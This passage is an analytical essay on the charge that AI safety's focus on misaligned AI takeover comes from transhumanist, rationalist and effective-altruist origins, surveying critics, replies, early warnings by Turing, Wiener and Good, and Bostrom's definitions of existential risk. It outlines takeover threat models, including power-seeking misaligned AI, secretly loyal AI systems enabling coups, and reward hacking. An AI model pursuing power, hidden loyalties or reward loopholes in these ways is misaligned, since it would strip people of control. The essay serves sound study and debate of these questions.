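# The charge that the AI safety community's focus on takeover comes from its ideology and origins

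## The charge, the people who make it and the people it is aimed at

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, especially catastrophic harm. Many people in it think the most likely catastrophe is that AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the world from humans. Critics say the field inherited this worry from a few futurist and philosophical movements, chiefly transhumanism, the rationalist community and effective altruism, and that people with a different background would look at the same technology and worry about other things. The charge has spread well beyond the academics who first made it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

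### Three sources of catastrophe

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. This could happen without any human wanting it. Everyone might die, or people might live on with no say in what happens. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the basic argument in four steps. First, some AI systems will before long be capable enough to threaten humanity's existence. Second, some of those systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Third, some of these will seek power to achieve their goals. Fourth, their power-seeking will disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for extinction or any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

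Misuse is a more familiar danger than takeover. In misuse, the AI does what its user asks, such as helping with a bioweapon or an attack on a power grid. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* attributes misuse risks to human decisions and actions, and classifies a takeover by a power-seeking, misaligned AI as an accident.

Another danger is concentration of human power, in which a small group uses AI that obeys it to gain and keep control over everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this could happen even in an established democracy. Today, anyone who wants to seize a state needs human supporters, who can refuse. A leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader no longer needs that support. The head of an AI project could also build secretly loyal systems and wait for the army to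 adopt them.

These three overlap. A coup by AI is also a human decision, so it could count as misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, has a single category for the centralization of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 puts loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability. Two people who disagree about which danger is largest may partly be classifying the same dangers differently.

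Someone who assigns most of the risk of AI catastrophe to misaligned takeover has what one can call the takeover emphasis, whatever they think the total risk is. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century and, when pressed to divide it up, gives 14 points to misaligned takeover, 4 to concentration of power and 2 to misuse. That person has the takeover emphasis, and so does someone whose total is only 2 percent, if 1.4 points of it are takeover. A person who says 20 percent but is mostly thinking of dictators does not. Both the total, which people in the field call p(doom), and the shares are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and adds that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

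80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit close to effective altruism, is an example of this emphasis. It has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* says that its profile of those risks "primarily concerned" AI developing goals at odds with human interests. It has since added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. In July 2026, its website menu listed loss of control first among its core problems and extreme power concentration second, with catastrophic AI misuse further down among "emerging priorities".

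A list like this ranks problems by how much good an extra person could do, so it is an imperfect guide to how likely its makers think each problem is. The staff of 80,000 Hours say they are unsure how likely power grabs are. They also say that so few people work on power grabs that the problem might deserve a newcomer's attention more than takeover does.

### The safety community and AI ethics

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forums and organisations that formed around preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, who both wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) as an existential risk. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their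 philosophical concerns into technical problems that engineers could work on. One was reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task. Another was safe exploration, or how a system can try new things without breaking anything important.

The term "AI safety" is associated with one group, which is a little odd. The simplest definition would cover any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find in *What Is AI Safety?* that this does not fit how safety researchers and organisations talk. Under that definition, a study of hiring software that turns down Black applicants would be safety research, but most people would call it AI ethics.

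AI ethics is the research tradition that studies the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of the AI ethics and AI safety camps, then disputes them. In these stereotypes, AI ethics people think AI's problems are fundamentally social, distrust claims about how powerful AI is becoming, and hold developers responsible for what they build. AI safety people supposedly think the problem is technical, believe those claims, and think competition between companies and countries leaves developers only partly in control.

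Bristow and two colleagues think one root difference between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible, if not zero, in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. The safety agenda leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda leans towards protecting those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Yet both camps support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and many people belong to neither camp. The dispute is still heated, and Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, partly to protect the individuals concerned.

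*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares an institute from each side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that governments or companies might get hold of a superintelligent AI. But it expects their advantage to be short-lived, because in the long run the AI systems would become the real centres of power. MIRI thus treats the concentration of human power as a stage on the way to takeover, which may be why people who reason this way see most of the risk in takeover. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, starts from the people AI already affects. It wants communities to hold developers to account and to have the right to refuse harmful technology altogether.

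The quarrel became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which drew over 30,000 signatures. Another letter, from the Center for AI Safety, ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI ethics researchers were furious. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the researcher Joanna Bryson called the second letter "openly regulatory interference", and that ethics researchers more broadly thought the safety community was fixated on long-term projections and failed to see the social side of the problem.

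### Seven movements and an acronym

TESCREAL is an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use for seven movements. Torres spent about ten years in these movements, much of that time working on AI safety. The short accounts below draw on Torres's own, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and on the more neutral definitions in Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which attacks the idea.

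- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, with far longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps new senses.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its followers also hoped to settle space and to create "posthuman" minds very different from ours.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that humans will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, after which technology will change faster than people can follow.
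- Cosmism, in the version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, looks forward to humans merging with machines and uploading their minds. Brennan considers it nearly a synonym for Extropianism.
- Rationalism here has nothing to do with Descartes. It means the community around Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, which dates from 2009, whose members try to reason better and were early to worry about AI.
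- Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took off in the 2010s with causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and has since become a large funder of AI safety.
- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time.

Part of the dispute is whether these seven views should be treated as one. Torres thinks they should, because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people are involved in several of them, and counts anyone with links to more than one as a "TESCREAList". Brennan grants that the label describes assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that AI is among the technologies that matter most for the future. But holding one of the views does not commit anyone to the others, and Brennan points out that many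 effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

Torres's own examples of people in the bundle include both Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone if development goes on as it is, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the chance of doom is very low and that building AI is a moral duty. So belonging to the bundle cannot, on its own, explain why anyone thinks most of the risk comes from takeover.

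### What the critics allege

Three groups of critics make the charge, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

AI ethics scholars allege that talk of a speculative future disaster takes attention and money away from people AI is harming now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes the same charge and adds that the safety community's idea of catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It also says that companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation.

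Gebru and Torres allege that the ambition to build AGI, and the fear of apocalypse that goes with it, come from the TESCREAL movements and, through them, from eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their paper is mainly about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, so the safety community is only one of its targets. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the AI safety field "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement".

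Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific and technical knowledge, focus more on how the community works today. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues allege that the community sustains its ideas through its own web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused in the process.

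These critics' explanations of why researchers disagree are not the only possible ones. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) quotes descriptions of the takeover worry as "ridiculously overblown" and "nonsense", but it also offers an explanation based on method. Some researchers think that work on where AI is heading has to be speculative, and that today's failings will pass. Others want to study what systems can be shown to do. That difference probably explains at least part of the split, and a researcher can hold either view without knowing anything about Extropianism.

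### Four claims in one

The charge bundles together four claims:

- The claim of descent: the takeover worry came historically from the TESCREAL movements.
- The claim of influence: that descent, and not evidence, explains why the community stresses takeover today.
- The claim of error: because of where it came from, the takeover emphasis is unjustified.
- The claim of diversion: the takeover emphasis draws attention and money away from present harms.

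Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose a woman on the committee of an old block of flats keeps warning that the water pipes will burst. She comes from a family of plumbers and learned to worry about pipes as a child, so the claim of descent is true. But if she is warning the committee because she found rust all over the basement last week, the claim of influence is false. If she has never been down there and only repeats what her father used to say, the claim of influence is true. The claim of error is still false if a surveyor's report she hasn't read recommends replacing every pipe in the building, because there are good grounds for her warning even though they aren't why she gives it. If the pipes are new, she is wrong, but the claim of diversion is false if the committee hears her out and still mends the lift on schedule. Diversion can also happen without error,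 since the pipes may really be rotten and fixing them may still use up the money for the lift.

People on both sides shift between these claims. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers think the influence of TESCREAL ideas undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of the safety agenda, which moves from a claim of influence to a claim of error. The usual defence is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. This answers the claim of error but not the claims of descent and influence. Bristow and colleagues also observe that a community can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions, or the other way round.

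Judging a belief false merely because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy, and answering an argument by attacking the person who makes it is an ad hominem. A belief's origins bear on whether it is mistaken only if they show that people would hold it whether or not it were true, or if the belief rests on trust in the speaker. Suppose a plumbers' daughter warns her neighbours about the pipes in their building. If she has raised the alarm in every building she ever lived in, including those with perfect pipes, the neighbours learn nothing from her warning. If the basement is locked and they have only her word, they can fairly ask how often she has been right and whether her brother is hoping for the repair contract. Once somebody unlocks the basement, they can look at the pipes themselves. Outsiders mostly have to take a forecaster's personal p(doom) on trust, so the forecaster's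 record and interests are relevant to it, but anyone can check the four-step argument for takeover.

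## Historical texts: where the worry about AI takeover came from

Documents can settle much of the claim about where the worry over AI takeover came from, because the people involved wrote nearly everything down in mailing lists, manifestos and papers they put online. The fullest attempt to trace this history is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru and Torres published in *First Monday* in April 2024.

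### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres start from the observation that AGI is an odd engineering goal. Engineers usually build a thing to do a job and then test whether it does that job, but nobody has said what AGI's job is. Its builders do not even agree on a definition, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would be hard to test. Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies lead some of the best-funded organisations on Earth to want to build AGI anyway, rather than attributing the race to misguided optimism.

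According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025), they use three kinds of source: the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on its projects and the money that connects them, and other scholars' work on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

The story starts with Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in Victorian England after Darwin. The first wave of eugenicists tried to change a population by having more children born to people with traits they admired and none to people they considered unfit. This takes many generations. Later advances in genetic engineering and biotechnology made possible a second wave, whose members could hope to change human beings within a single generation.

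Transhumanism connects the two waves. One of its early advocates was the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event with Gebru, Torres explained that someone who thinks breeding can produce the best possible human may see no reason to stop there and may start planning a superior "posthuman" species. The Extropians took up that ambition with the second wave's tools. Gebru said at the same event that she had long seen eugenic undertones in AI but was surprised by how direct this link was.

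The step from Huxley to the Extropians is the weakest in the chain. Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* came out in 1957, some thirty years before the Extropians, and their use of the same word is poor evidence that they learned from him. The essay is also about how human beings could surpass themselves and expresses no fear of machines, so the Extropians could have taken from it a wish to improve people, but not a fear of AI.

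The lineage is much clearer from the Extropians onward, where it can be traced through named people. Torres traces it in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the idea. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky went on to found the rationalist community and hired Goertzel, the modern cosmist, at his Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Goertzel popularised the term AGI, which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that Torres credits with helping DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Bostrom, another Extropian, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism,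 had written a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom before the effective altruism movement existed.

Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as one bundle partly because of their common descent and overlapping membership. They also argue that the movements share an eschatology, a doctrine of how everything ends, with paradise if AGI turns out well and doom if it does not. They find the attitudes of the old eugenicists throughout the bundle, for instance in a preoccupation with IQ and in support for the work of Charles Murray, whom they consider a scientific racist. Finally, they cite the bundle's great influence, since billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn have together put tens of billions of dollars into it. That influence is a reason to study the movements, but it is hard to see why it is a reason to group them together.

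Another reason for the acronym was brevity. Torres says that early drafts repeatedly described Bostrom as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, wrote about the Singularity, shaped rationalism and effective altruism, and co-founded longtermism. The acronym shortened this to "Bostrom is a TESCREAList."

In the rest of the paper, Jaiswal lists four kinds of damage. Companies build systems that are supposed to do anything, so nobody can design a proper test for them. Training those systems uses enormous resources, and the environmental harm falls mostly on people who are already badly off. Companies talk about software as though it were human, which helps them avoid blame for what they do to workers and users. And they call themselves AI safety organisations while they make unsafe products and gather power. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on well-defined,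 well-scoped systems instead. A hospital can test a program that looks for fractures by giving it X-rays, but nobody knows what to give a system that is meant to do everything. This conclusion is about testing, so a reader could accept it without knowing about Galton.

### From wanting AGI to fearing it

Gebru and Torres grant that many people who work on AGI do not see themselves as close to any of these movements. They claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, whatever the people involved believe. Extending this claim to the emphasis on takeover requires a further step, because a reason for wanting to build AGI is not in itself a reason to expect it to seize control.

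Torres's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, published in Truthdig, makes the same claim about the origin of AI safety as the interview with Hendrix. According to Torres, the field assumes that an AGI with the right values will grant all of the movement's wishes, including immortality for everyone who wants it, while an AGI with the wrong values will by default kill everybody. In the Truthdig essay on the acronym, Torres argues that longtermists pioneered research on making AGI safe because they wanted a vast future population to exist and thought a safe AGI would make this much more likely.

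Others go further and link the worry to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* credits Gebru and Torres with showing that the "intellectual roots of the AI safety movement" connect to second-wave eugenics, although Gebru and Torres's own abstract is about the goal of building AGI. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics trace all of the alignment camp's concerns to eugenics. They also report a rival explanation, that members of an elite have little to fear from AI unless it harms everyone, so they notice dangers to everyone. Because this explanation rests on social position, it should apply equally to rich bankers who have never heard of transhumanism, but most rich bankers do not seem to worry about misaligned AI.

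### What the early documents contain

If the emphasis on takeover came from the Extropians, their writings should show it. Torres's list of founding documents begins with *The Extropian Principles* by Max More, who founded the movement. The 1998 version includes principles such as perpetual progress, self-transformation and "practical optimism", and is far from a warning about technology.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, alongside people who hoped to freeze their bodies or upload their minds. Superintelligence was a normal topic there long before it was one at universities, and this matters for the claim of descent. People who later built the AI safety community learned to talk about machines smarter than humans in a place where nobody laughed. (Bostrom also sent the list a racist email in 1996, which Torres found and made public many years later.)

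Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*, also on Torres's list, is the most striking of these texts. In the first version, which he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he declared that the interim meaning of life was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible". He argued that a superintelligence could end suffering and death, and that more people would die with every day of delay. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build one. He was not much worried about its goals, because he thought that if there was a right thing to do, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and do it.

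In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky changed his mind and came to think that intelligence makes a system better at achieving its goals but does not tend to change them. On this view, a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would pursue it very capably. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he described his earlier view as a serious mistake that had taken him years to admit. Torres dates the change to the same period, saying at the Truthdig event that Yudkowsky "got a bit more anxious about the singularity".

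This is a problem for the claim that Yudkowsky's background led him to worry about takeover, because he had the same friends and the same hopes before and after he began to worry. While he relied on the ideas he had inherited, he wanted to reach superintelligence quickly, and he started to worry when he found a flaw in those ideas. Torres would reply that he never gave up the hope, and Yudkowsky does still want superintelligence eventually, once somebody knows how to give it the right goals. His background may well explain why he thought about superintelligence for years when almost nobody else did, but it does not explain why he concluded that it was dangerous, since he had first reached the opposite conclusion.

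Bostrom's early papers also lacked the emphasis on takeover, though he was as much a transhumanist then as later. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were. The first four are deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and "badly programmed superintelligence." Further on, the paper lists a repressive world government, and also a person who uploads their own mind, improves it and takes over, which is close to what people now call concentration of power.

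Torres quotes a passage from the same paper as evidence of eugenic thinking. In it, Bostrom considered whether less intelligent people might have more children for so long that humanity would evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He thought the process too slow to matter, since genetic engineering would arrive first, but Galton would have recognised the concern. The paper's entry on superintelligence does not depend on this passage.

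A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. This is the takeover worry in its modern form. Even there, he suggested that it might be good to get superintelligence early, because it could protect us from other dangers such as nanotechnology. By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), AI had become central to his work. His transhumanism cannot explain this change of emphasis over those twelve years, because he was a transhumanist from the start. Perhaps he was persuaded by better arguments, or perhaps he spent too much time with people who agreed with him, but the papers don't show which.

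### Warnings from outside the seven movements

The worry about AI takeover is older than any of the seven movements in their modern form. In 1863 Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist, wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines were evolving faster than animals and would one day be to us what we are to horses and dogs. He recommended destroying all machines, though it is unclear how seriously he meant it.

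Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk in Manchester. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon overtake us. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we would have "to expect the machines to take control". He said this almost in passing and proposed no way to prevent it.

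Norbert Wiener's warning came closest to what safety researchers say now. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article for *Science*, he discussed a program that had learned to beat its own author at draughts. He warned that such a machine can act too fast for its users to step in before the damage is done, so they had better be sure that the goal they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire". The machine only has to be fast and good at pursuing the wrong goal to be dangerous, even if it is not conscious, superhuman or malicious.

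I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway machine self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He favoured building it, and his article opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on doing so soon. Late in life he came to suspect that "survival" should have been "extinction".

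None of these men belonged to any of the seven movements, so the worry did not begin there. It is harder to say whether their worry counts as independent of the movements, because the movements read them. The main link is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who quoted Good at length in a paper for a NASA conference in 1993. Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would end the human era, and named physical extinction as one possible outcome. The Extropians took the idea of a Singularity largely from him, and so did the young Yudkowsky. Writers on the subject still cite these works as one tradition. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), for example, lists Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge within the first seven entries of its bibliography. Good therefore influenced the AI safety community, so his work cannot count as independent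 support for its view. Turing and Good were not independent of each other either.

Wiener is the best candidate for an independent origin. He came to the problem from control engineering, five years before Good's article, and his argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a posthuman future. But he did not emphasize takeover. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that the real danger of such machines was that some group of people would use them to increase its control over everyone else. Together with Bostrom's 2002 list, this suggests that people can quite easily arrive at the worry about takeover from several directions, and that the habit of ranking it above human misuse developed later.

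A critic could say that Turing's generation was not really outside this ideology. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that AI as a whole has always had eugenic undertones, going back to John McCarthy and others who named the field. That may be true. But if all of AI shares these origins, they can't explain why some researchers fear takeover and others think it is nonsense.

### Replies to the acronym

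Brennan thinks that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of its participants. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI is important, that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. They could not have their argument without these assumptions. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting, free criticism of rulers and one law for everybody. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what the parties have in common, but the peasant could not infer much from it about how either party wants to set taxes. Brennan adds that many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

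Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect that AI could drive us extinct within thirty years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." People in these movements expect powerful AI soon and think the danger is large. They don't typically reason from a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by an astronomical number of future lives. Brennan's best evidence that someone can reject transhumanism and still want AI stopped is Torres, who rejects the whole bundle but supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has also written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps advancing at its present rate.

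Brennan shows that the dispute is over a probability, but not that the probability came from evidence. Two people can disagree about how likely extinction is because one of them has spent fifteen years among people who all find it obvious. Brennan also ends the essay by attributing Torres's criticism to a rejection of technological progress as such, which is the same kind of argument Brennan objects to in Torres.

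Torres answers in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that Brennan has misunderstood the acronym. Torres and Gebru never said that all members hold the same views, and Torres would not count some effective altruists as members. Torres imagines a map of ideologies on which the seven are in different places when seen up close but merge when seen from across the room. Gebru and Torres would be more than five feet away. Torres thinks that members who insist on the differences between the seven suffer from what Freud called the narcissism of small differences.

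In this answer, Torres also changed the definition. In 2023, a TESCREAList was anyone with links to more than one of the movements. In the later essay, a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create a posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building our successors. This definition is better because it refers to people's beliefs rather than their associations. It also excludes much of the AI safety community. For example, a researcher who reads LessWrong, takes effective altruist money, expects a takeover and wants ordinary humans to go on living on Earth fits only the 2023 definition. If the bundle is to explain why that researcher stresses takeover, it has to do so through the researcher's associations, because the researcher doesn't hold the belief that now defines it.

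James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the acronym from the left in 2023, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and has long argued for a left-wing transhumanism, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. They share some of Torres and Gebru's objections to these philosophies, and more of their objections to the billionaires. But they regard the bundle as a conspiracy theory, in which a critic infers a hidden reactionary plan from links between companies, universities and charities. They quote a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who calls the label an excuse for lazy scholarship because it lets a critic treat many ideas as one thing and then condemn it for what a single member said. Hughes and Sennesh themselves object that the critics leave out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies.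 They made the case again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

Torres calls the conspiracy charge risible, replying that the bundle describes where Silicon Valley's outlook came from and that Hughes and Sennesh relied on a handful of social media posts, writing before Torres and Gebru had published anything on it. Torres is right to reject the charge, because a conspiracy theory needs a secret, and there is nothing secret about a shared office, a job at the Singularity Institute or a conference with advertised speakers. The complaint about the progressive wings is much stronger. If both socialists and libertarians drew on Huxley's idea, then tracing transhumanism back to Huxley does not show what a present-day transhumanist thinks about race or AI.

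*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics. It traces their language about millenarian prophecy to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century, and concludes that they speak from a much narrower tradition than they admit. This genealogy does not refute Torres any more than Torres's refutes Yudkowsky. But it does show how easy such genealogies are to produce, since nearly every idea can be traced to a disreputable source if one looks for long enough.

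### Two members who disagree

The claim of influence is hardest to reconcile with the views of two people on Torres's own list. Yudkowsky wants the world to halt the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen, who put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, wants to speed it up.

Torres replies that they have almost everything in common, and supports this with an even starker contrast, between Yudkowsky and Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. Both want superintelligence to exist, spread through the galaxy and harvest the energy of the stars. Verdon has said he would not mind if it replaced humanity. Yudkowsky has said he would in the end sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy their existence. The one significant difference Torres sees is that Yudkowsky insists the machines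 must share our values, so he wants a pause until someone knows how to ensure that.

Torres's description of what the two men hope for is fair, and it should unsettle anyone who thinks a "doomer" must be fond of humanity as it is. But it doesn't explain the emphasis on takeover, because it leaves unexplained the one difference Torres sees between the two camps. Torres said at the 2023 event that they have the same vision of the future but differ in "their probability estimates that AGI is going to kill everybody".

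Suppose two sisters grow up on a farm. Both check the forecast ten times a day, while their friends in town hardly ever do. One expects a drought this summer and the other a record harvest. The farm explains why they both care so much about the weather, but not why one of them expects a drought. To explain that, somebody would have to ask what she has been reading or look at the reservoir. The TESCREAL movements probably influenced Yudkowsky and Andreessen as the farm influenced the sisters, by making superintelligence seem real and important decades before most people had thought about it.

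Two men are too few to show whether membership makes a person more likely to worry about takeover. It very likely does, if only because someone who never thinks about superintelligence cannot worry about it taking over. A fair test would compare members with outsiders who also expect very powerful AI.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, are well-known outsiders of this kind. Both began to warn publicly about losing control of AI in 2023. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that neither had belonged to the bundle, and she attributed their change of mind to contact with people who did. Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. Hinton and Bengio themselves say that AI had improved much faster than they expected. Torres recalled at the same event that people in the movement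 had struggled for years to get the two to take superintelligence seriously. If contact were enough, those earlier efforts should have worked. The movement had become richer and far better known by 2023, which may have helped, but AI had changed much more than the movement had.

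## Analysis of the argument: what takeover worry owes to transhumanist and longtermist values

History alone can't settle whether the fear of takeover rests on transhumanist or longtermist values, because an argument may not depend on the values of the people who first made it. A more direct test is to remove those values from the argument and see what remains. Torres makes the most direct case that they can't be removed, arguing that they are part of the field's basic vocabulary.

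### Torres's argument from definitions

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that AI safety, as its founders conceived it, is a plan for reaching a posthuman utopia, a universe full of digital people. On this account, creating it would require genetic engineering, nanotechnology and above all superintelligent AI, but these technologies could also kill everyone, through malice or by accident. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that we give up whole fields of research to avoid the danger. Torres says Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it meant giving up the utopia. Bostrom then introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that would prevent the utopia, so a permanent ban on the technologies would also count as an existential catastrophe.

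From there, the argument is short:

1. An existential catastrophe is any outcome in which the posthuman utopia never comes about.
2. Aligning a superintelligence means ensuring that it does not cause an existential catastrophe.
3. So aligning a superintelligence means getting it to bring about the posthuman utopia.

Torres expects ordinary humans would not last long in this utopia, and therefore calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist". *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), an appeal to journalists, repeats this claim and warns that a superintelligence aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably mean the end of our species.

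The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Suppose a superintelligence cures cancer and then shuts itself down for good. It has neither prevented nor brought about anyone's utopia. People could still become posthuman without its help, or decide not to. Torres could add the premise that nobody can reach the utopia without a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky seems to believe. But then the conclusion depends on a prediction about technology as well as on what the words mean.

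### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Torres's first premise has a good deal of support in Bostrom's writing. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) divides the disasters that would end intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" into four kinds. In one kind, a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. This would happen if a world government stopped technological progress forever, or if becoming posthuman proved too difficult.

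In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the idea but renamed it "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest possible control over nature. He also defined "humanity" as intelligent life that comes from Earth, so posthumans count as humanity. He wrote that permanently preventing any such change in our biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, a claim that someone who disliked transhumanism would be very unlikely to make.

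But Torres's version leaves out the half of the definition that counts extinction as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone was on the way to utopia. In 2002 Bostrom considered a crunch much less likely than a sudden end and advised against letting crunches dominate people's thinking. He classed badly programmed superintelligence as a sudden end, giving the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. People can object to that outcome without holding transhumanist values.

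The 2013 paper also gives reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that have nothing to do with posthumans. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a project that people share across generations. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that most people alive would presumably vote against extinction. He also suggests that God might be displeased if we destroyed his masterpiece.

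The table compares his definition with the view of someone who has no interest in posthumans and only wants people to go on living freely on Earth.

| Outcome | Under Bostrom's definition | For someone who only wants free human life on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and pursues a worthless goal | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI takes control for good, and people live on with no say | Catastrophe, unless its goals are very good | Catastrophe |
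| A human tyrant uses AI to rule for ever | Catastrophe, unless the tyrant's goals are very good | Catastrophe |
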